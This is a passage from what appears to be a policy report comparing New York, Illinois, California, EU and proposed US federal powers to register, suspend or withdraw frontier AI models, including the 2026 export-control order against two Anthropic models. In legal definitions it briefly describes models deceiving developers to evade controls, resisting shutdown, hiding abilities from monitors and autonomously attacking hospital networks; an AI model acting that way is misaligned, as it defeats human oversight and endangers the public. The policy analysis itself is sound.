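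The penalty for not registering is small. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The EU's maximum for a company of that size would be about forty times as much. The penalty clause also applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, and a company's lawyers may well use that omission to contest a penalty.

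The state's Attorney General can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply to a large developer that fails to transmit a document the Act requires, which might include the registration statement. The Paypers, a news site on the payments industry, reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that did not register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week after the portal opened, so a specific team will be responsible for such cases.

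Officials could learn more about Model B from the report that every frontier developer must publish on its website before or at a model's release. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside testers took part. DIGIT's staff could compile a list of released models from these reports, but they would still not know where the models run, and they might miss a modified version if the developer did not consider the changes substantial.

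Large developers must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk for models in internal use, normally every quarter. The current guidance gives them 30 days after the quarter ends. A developer that assessed a powerful new model on 2 January and started using it in-house the same day could therefore wait until 30 April to tell the state. This is a long delay when a model may be out of date within a year, but China and the EU would not necessarily learn even this much about a model that never reaches the market.

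DIGIT could correct much of this without new legislation. The Act lets it prescribe the form of the statement and requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT can also consider further reporting requirements through its own rules. It could reasonably ask for the name of each frontier model, the companies that host it and an emergency number staffed around the clock. A developer might object that the legislature chose to register companies rather than models, but the Act's wording gives DIGIT a fairly good argument.

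### Incident reports in three states

California was the first of the three states to regulate frontier developers, with a law known as SB 53 that took effect in January 2026. The law does not create a register, but developers must file reports with the California Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, according to a summary from the Governor of California (2025). Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The office will therefore know who the large developers are, but it may not learn of a smaller one until after an incident.

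Illinois has a stricter law than New York. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to National Law Review. From 1 January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement almost identical to New York's on file with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. They must renew it every year, rather than every two years as in New York.

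Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. Officials could use these summaries to automatically compile a national list of the models large developers have released, because the largest developers release the same models in every state. This requirement may do more to create a register of models than the registration duty does.

New York and Illinois require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. All three states require disclosure within 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the developer makes that disclosure to whichever authority suits the danger, which may be the police, so the office that handles AI could learn of it later.

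The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and the New York and Illinois laws define it narrowly. They list four kinds: someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury; the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured; a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm; or the model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

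The attacks on the hospitals might not fit any of these. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. If the criminals directed Model B step by step, Developer A could argue that it had nothing to report. It would also have nothing to report if a foreign intelligence service copied Model B's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, although officials would very much want to know. A better definition would include any theft of a frontier model's weights and any serious attack in which the model gave substantial help.

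A developer can find a dangerous ability in testing before anyone misuses it. None of the four kinds of incident covers that discovery unless the model deceived its developer. If the model is released, the finding should appear in the published risk summary, which may not be published until the day of release. If the model is used in-house, the finding should appear in the quarterly summary, which may come months later.

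The rules also leave a gap for smaller frontier developers. In New York, a company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP but has revenue below $500 million does not have to register. It must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but the Attorney General can penalize only large developers for failing to do so. The California legislature acknowledged part of the problem in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. Model A is an example of a model behind the frontier.

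From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check some of what it reports. Mondaq, a legal news service, calls this the first state requirement of its kind. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer then publishes a redacted version of the audit report.

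The audit partly answers the worry that nobody would verify the entries in a register. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit would be more useful to officials if the auditor also had to confirm a list of the developer's models, with the compute used for each and the platforms that host them.

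California also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can disclose catastrophic dangers and violations of the law, and they can sue if the company retaliates. An engineer who knew that the company had understated a model's risks could tell the state before an auditor arrived. Illinois protects such employees too and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

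### From a federal duty to a voluntary test

The United States once required companies to report on advanced AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry for national defence. Companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected and what happened when testers tried to make the model do harm. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

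This would have told officials about Model B while it was still in training, which none of the state laws does reliably. It would also have told them where someone could train a similar model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. Each quarter, companies would have declared any large training runs planned for the next six months and then answered the department's questions. According to Digital Watch, companies would have reported on tests of their models, including tests of whether the models could help with cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

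The department had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could end the duty on his first day in office because it rested on a presidential order rather than a statute written for the purpose. A legislature that wants a lasting register should create it by statute, as New York and Illinois have done.

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give federal agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its wider release, according to Mondaq. Whether a model is covered depends on its cyber abilities, measured against classified benchmarks. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or distributing AI models.

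Officials can learn things from voluntary testing that they would not learn from any existing filing. Government specialists who tested Model B for a few weeks might find out how well it breaks into networks, an ability that Developer A's own tests may have understated. A capability threshold could also cover Model A, which is too small for the state laws. Developers have a harder time training for secret benchmarks, but outsiders cannot judge whether those benchmarks are good. Developers can also decline to take part without breaking any rule.

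On the night of the hospital attacks, federal officials would have good information about Model B if Developer A had volunteered it, and perhaps none if it had not. They could ask New York for the company's contacts. A lack of information might hardly matter with a well-known American developer, since senior officials already know whom to call. The government took Claude Fable 5 offline without a national register in the same month as Trump's order. Officials would have much more difficulty with a little-known company whose model had suddenly proved dangerous.

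Congress may replace parts of the state laws. Two days after Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require large developers to disclose information about their models and hire approved auditors, according to Mondaq. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, and it defines development as what a developer does before deployment.

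Under that wording, New York might lose its quarterly summaries on models that a company has not released but keep its incident reports on those already in use. The registration duty would be harder to classify, because it covers developing, deploying and operating a model together. Even if most of the register survived, the states could lose their best source of information on unreleased models. Before removing that source, Congress should require developers to disclose at least as much to a federal office that can answer calls at night.

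## When the law lets a government suspend or withdraw a model

A law that lets a government suspend or withdraw a model must specify what triggers the power, who must prove what, who decides, and how soon a court can review the decision. The EU already has such a law. In the United States, members of Congress have introduced several bills, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft.

These laws and bills differ most over a model that is dangerous but has not yet hurt anybody. Suppose Developer A, which earns $600 million a year, offers Model B (2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) as a hosted service. Outside testers find that the model can break into a copy of a hospital network and shut it down without human help. Nobody has yet used the model for such an attack, but the testers estimate that an attack through software that many hospitals share would probably cause about $400 million in damage, with a one-in-five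 chance of more than $1 billion.

### The European procedure

Under the EU's AI Act, a case can begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Article 90 lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The testers' results on Model B would probably justify an alert, because the panel needs only grounds for suspicion.

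The European Commission may then ask Developer A for its technical documentation and any other information needed to check that it complies with the Act. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to the source code. The AI Office usually has to show first that the documents were insufficient, but it can skip this step after an alert about a systemic risk.

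Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for withdrawal, so on a literal reading the Commission could request a withdrawal without an evaluation. It would still have to consider the withdrawal necessary and appropriate, and EU courts would expect it to have considered milder measures.

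The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If Developer A offered to refuse hacking tasks from users whose identity it had not verified, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the case. The model would stay available to hospitals and their security staff, but the arrangement would work only if the safeguard was hard to get past.

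Although Article 93 uses the word "request", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. The maximum fine is the same as for failing to notify the Commission of a model, which for Developer A is 3% of turnover, or $18 million. Article 101 sets no daily penalty, so a company that earned more than the maximum fine from a dangerous model might be tempted to keep it running and pay.

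The Act gives no overall deadline. If Developer A had two weeks to supply documents, the evaluation took a month, and the company then had the usual minimum of ten working days to respond, the Commission could act after about 58 days. In an emergency, it could skip the optional document request and dialogue, and shorten or omit the hearing. It could therefore issue an order within days, but would have to defend its claim of urgency in court.

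After the decision, Developer A would have two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court. The model would stay off the market in the meantime unless the court's president suspended the decision. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may be out of reach.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model in the four months since then. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's first cases are likely to involve newer ones.

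### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main American bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but only if the Secretary finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

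A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Model B could attack the hospitals by itself, and a one-in-five chance of damage above $1 billion is probably material. Officials could also argue that shutting down many hospitals at once would seriously injure more than 50 patients.

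The hardest word to interpret is "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". The Secretary could argue that Model B presents an imminent catastrophic risk today because any customer could use it to start an attack at any time. Developer A would reply that there must be signs of an actual attack, since otherwise every dangerous model on the market would qualify and "imminent" would add nothing. Both readings are plausible. Congress could settle the matter by stating whether a dangerous ability shown in testing is enough when the public already has access to the model.

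The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, effective as soon as Developer A received it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Officials could therefore stop Model B on the day they received the test results and keep it offline for 135 days before having to make a second finding.

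An order can cover the whole model or only particular users, purposes or means of access. It can also apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. The Secretary could, for example, let hospitals keep using Model B for patient records while forbidding Developer A to let it run hacking tools. The order must also state the conditions for lifting it. These provisions make a mistaken order much less harmful, and the EU should copy the requirement to state the conditions.

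An order would also bind anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer. It could therefore bind the cloud platforms that sell access to Model B, if officials had sent them a copy.

Developer A could ask for an expedited hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to the federal district court in Washington and, if it lost, to the appeals court there. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes court review of provisional orders as limited, although developers could still make constitutional claims. A company might therefore find it hard to get a judge to reconsider the evidence during the first 45 days.

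The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day. After two days Developer A could owe more than the EU's maximum fine for a company of its size. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary, adds that someone who wilfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent another department from using a vaguer law with fewer safeguards. However, an official could describe the danger differently, as an export control matter, for instance, which was the legal basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

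### After an incident, or after a refusal

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to keep the technical ability to cut off individual users or shut down a whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, but only after a "covered incident" outside testing.

An incident can be a system resisting a lawful order to shut down, hiding an ability or action from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It can also be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Only the last kind requires harm, so the Secretary could act early against a model that was escaping human control. But the Secretary could not act against Model B, because it has shown its hacking skill only in tests.

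The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as the power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Its readers might expect the bill to cover Model B, but a court would apply the bill's text. If the sponsors want the power to cover dangerous abilities, they would need to add those abilities to the list of incidents.

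The bill's size threshold is unusual because Congress would set it in dollars. The bill would cover systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. With H100 chips rented at $2 an hour, training Model B would cost about $278 million. Training Model A would cost almost exactly $100 million, so a small change in rental prices would determine whether the bill covered it. As computing gets cheaper, larger and larger training runs will fall below the threshold.

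A provider must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If this phrase refers to one particular system, a new model would be exempt during its first year because it had no revenue the year before. The Secretary could correct this in the yearly update of the definitions that the bill requires.

If Model B caused a covered incident, Developer A would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and usage records, and tell users what was happening. Disobeying the order could cost the company $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for that court to rule.

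The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and a developer that did would be fined at least $1 million a day.

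If Developer A refused to let the department test Model B, it would have to stop offering the model. Even if it cooperated and the tests confirmed the danger, the bill would give officials no power to suspend the model. Within about a year, the department would report its results to Congress and recommend a permanent system of oversight.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and great enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

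These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is much stricter. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department could not shut down a model by itself, even after finding an imminent risk, and would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

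Developer A would probably fall under the draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the policy framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. An outside evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. If the department's lawyers then needed three days to prepare a case and the judge ruled within a day, Model B could be offline after about a week. But if the judge thought that "imminent" required signs of an actual attack, the judge would not issue the order.

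Anthropic, which the law would regulate, has an interest in how this power works. In June the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the company had been in court with the Defense Department since March. A law that allowed only one department to act, and only through a judge, would protect Anthropic against both kinds of treatment. Other companies have interests too. Amuse on X cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act.

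A company's self-interest is a reason to seek independent opinions of its proposal, though it does not make the proposal wrong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His assessment seems right about the government's power to stop a model's distribution. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if its own bill would be a strong federal law.

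### New York's dropped ban and the White House accord

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting criminally without meaningful human intervention. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction as well as a fine.

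This ban would have covered Model B before any attack. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that a one-in-five chance of such damage was unreasonable. Developer A would have argued that its safeguards and the model's benefits made the risk acceptable. A judge could have granted a temporary order within days, but a final ruling would probably have taken months.

The ban was the clearest example of the vagueness that Governor Hochul complained about, and legislators dropped it from the final version. A developer deciding whether to release Model B would have had to guess how a court would later weigh a danger that nobody had measured well. Supporters of the ban could fairly answer that courts decide what is reasonable in accident cases every day, though in those cases the accident has already happened and the judge knows how bad it was. The legislature could have kept the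 ban and listed the tests and results that make a risk unreasonable.

President Trump's administration has relied mainly on executive orders and voluntary pledges, according to CNA. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. It is not legally enforceable. If Developer A had signed it, the auditor might have told the board about Model B, and the board could have withdrawn the model the same day. But officials could not use the accord to overrule the board if it preferred to keep selling the model.

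The table shows what each text would allow against Model B, on the assumption that Congress had passed the bills.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | Order possible? | On what evidence | How soon | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Yes | Grounds for thinking withdrawal necessary, normally an evaluation | Days if urgent; otherwise about two months | Afterwards |
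| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Secretary of Commerce | Probably | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Same day | Afterwards, and limited at first |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Perhaps | Proof to the judge of a foreseeable, imminent risk | About a week | Before the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending in the House | Secretary of Homeland Security | No | An incident outside testing | After the incident | Afterwards |
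| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Pending in the Senate | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | No | Refusal to take part in testing | – | – |
| RAISE Act, first version | Ban dropped | State court, at the Attorney General's request | Perhaps | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Days for a temporary order | Before the order |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | No | – | – | – |

### A high bar or a low one

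People who want a high bar and a judge's approval worry about honest mistakes and about officials who use a safety power against companies they dislike. Mistakes are likely because tests of dangerous abilities are still unreliable. For example, the copied hospital network might have lacked defences that real hospitals have. A suspension would take Model B away from every customer, including security teams that use it to repair hospital software.

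Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows why the second worry is serious. The department declared the company a threat to its supply chain after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the declaration violated the company's constitutional rights. Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make an example of the company and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

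The case concerned the government's own use of Anthropic's models, not an order to take a dangerous model offline. But an official willing to misuse one security power may misuse another. Requiring officials to put their evidence in writing, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make misuse harder, and requiring a judge to see that evidence before the order takes effect would make it harder still.

The same case offers some support for reviewing orders afterwards. Anthropic sued in March, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's action on 26 March but delayed the block for seven days so that the government could appeal. The final ruling took about five more months. A large company can survive a few weeks under a government order, but a start-up with one product might run out of money before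 a judge heard its case.

People who want a low standard of proof point out that officials can lift a mistaken suspension but cannot undo an attack. Developer A earns about $1.6 million a day, so suspending all its products for 45 days would cost about $74 million in revenue. If an attack would do $1 billion in damage, the suspension is worth this cost if it prevents an attack that had at least a 7.4% chance of happening in those 45 days. With the testers' central estimate of $400 million in damage, the minimum chance is 18.5%. Both are far below the "more likely than not" standard that American courts normally require in civil cases.

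This rough calculation leaves out what customers would lose, which would raise the required probability, and deaths in the hospitals, which would lower it. A larger problem is that nobody knows the probability of an attack. Testers can measure whether Model B is able to break into a network, but not whether a criminal will use it to do so. Officials who fear blame for an attack will tend to guess too high, while developers will guess too low.

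Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but objected that its strongest power becomes available too late. It wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The change would benefit Fathom's own approach to regulation, but the objection is sound. If officials could order a developer to strengthen its model's refusals based only on evidence that the model had a dangerous ability, they would rarely need to decide whether an attack was imminent.

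The $1 billion threshold raises a similar problem. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading developers caused widespread deaths or damage on that scale. Officials would therefore have no past case to compare with Model B and would rely entirely on estimates. A law could use a lower threshold for mild measures, such as blocking a single function, and keep $1 billion for suspending the whole model.

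Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety wanted developers to prove that their models were safe. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on the government instead. That is reasonable for a suspension, because a developer cannot prove that nobody will misuse its model. But the developer holds most of the evidence, including the model's usage records and test results. If Developer A refused to share these, the law could let the Secretary or the judge assume that the missing evidence would have supported the order.

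Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the danger is great enough, which makes the choice between prior approval and a later hearing less important. But a judge with no technical background might hesitate for a week while the model stays online. A legislature could let the Secretary suspend a hosted model for 72 hours on reasonable grounds and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A mistaken 72-hour suspension would cost Developer A about $5 million in revenue. An official who wanted to punish a company could do only limited damage before having to show a judge the evidence.

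### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought Congress could combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. Lieu wanted the AI Kill Switch Act to pass this year. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

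The next Congress will be more favourable to regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

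But the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". He might still accept giving his own Commerce Secretary the power to stop models, since his administration has already stopped two without that power. He would have more reason to object to the clause that prevents other officials from acting.

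The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which Model B has. Officials would not have to show that an attack was imminent, but the bill would also stop a great deal of research unrelated to hacking. The law firm expects some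 openings for legislation but considers the scope and timing uncertain.

The FRONTIER Act remains the most likely basis for a federal power to stop a model, though perhaps in a different form. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. If Congress passed a bill that followed this outline, New York could probably bring back its ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk.

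## The US export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to take two Anthropic models offline. At the time it had none of the powers in the bills now before Congress. The models were offline within hours of the order, but it is still unclear whether the order was lawful.

### From release to return

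Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. It had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

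The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

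The two sides describe the next step differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request and calls the affair a misunderstanding.

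Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. Anthropic had disabled both for every customer by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Anthropic staff began meeting officials almost daily. That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, to be answered by 26 June, about his legal authority, his evidence and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The four members included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sponsors of two of the bills on stopping models.

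Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, almost nineteen days after the shutdown.

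### A licence requirement sent by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies can usually tell from published rules and lists whether they need a licence. BIS can also send an individual company a confidential "is-informed" letter saying that a particular kind of export now needs one. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

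BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters typically concerned particular customers who might be involved in weapons programmes, and that a public rule often followed. A chipmaker that received a letter could stop selling to the named customer and continue the rest of its business.

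According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, the letter required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The regulations define a foreign person as an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the US. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, but named no customer and set no end date.

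The order applied inside the United States because, under the "deemed export" rule, a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa used Fable 5 to edit a spreadsheet, Commerce would treat this as an export to France.

Commerce relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk but did not explain how the services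 would use the models.

Formally, Anthropic could still have exported the models with a licence, and Lutnick explained how to apply for one. Licensing makes sense for a chipmaker with a few dozen foreign buyers, but much less for a chatbot that anyone can sign up for with an email address.

### Why American customers lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The R Street Institute notes that companies do not normally ask for nationality when someone opens an account, and a cheap commercial service can disguise the country a user is connecting from. Even perfect location data would not have shown that a French engineer in Boston was a foreign national. With penalties threatened and no grace period, the only safe way to comply was to shut out Americans as well.

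The letter also fit the danger poorly because it restricted only foreigners' access. If a way around the safeguards could help a foreign spy, it could also help an American criminal, whom the letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving. An American could still have passed the model's answers to anyone abroad. The order protected the public from misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

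The permission Lutnick gave on 26 June avoided the nationality problem. He listed approved organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic then had to check only which organisation an account belonged to, which it already knew for its business customers. If the letter of 12 June had included such a list, hospitals, banks and security firms might have kept their access.

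The stop also affected companies that had received no letter. Anthropic later promised to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so customers there had evidently lost it too. Officials did not need a separate order for each platform, because Anthropic was willing and able to withdraw the model everywhere.

Customers had to find out where they were using the models. A sales platform or a programming tool can send requests to Fable 5 without its users knowing, and some software switches to a provider's newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for such connections, including any through resellers and managed services, and to record when each one stopped. The law firm warned that a foreign employee might still reach a controlled model indirectly. These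 hidden connections are a reason for regulators to include the exact model names and technical identifiers in the order, so that customers can search their systems for them.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The first legal question is whether giving someone abroad access to Fable 5 counts as an "export". When somebody in Paris uses the model, its weights do not move. The Commerce Department may control sending an item abroad and the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an exchange with a chatbot is probably neither, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code.

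Commerce's past statements support that view. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In each, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied for years on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June.

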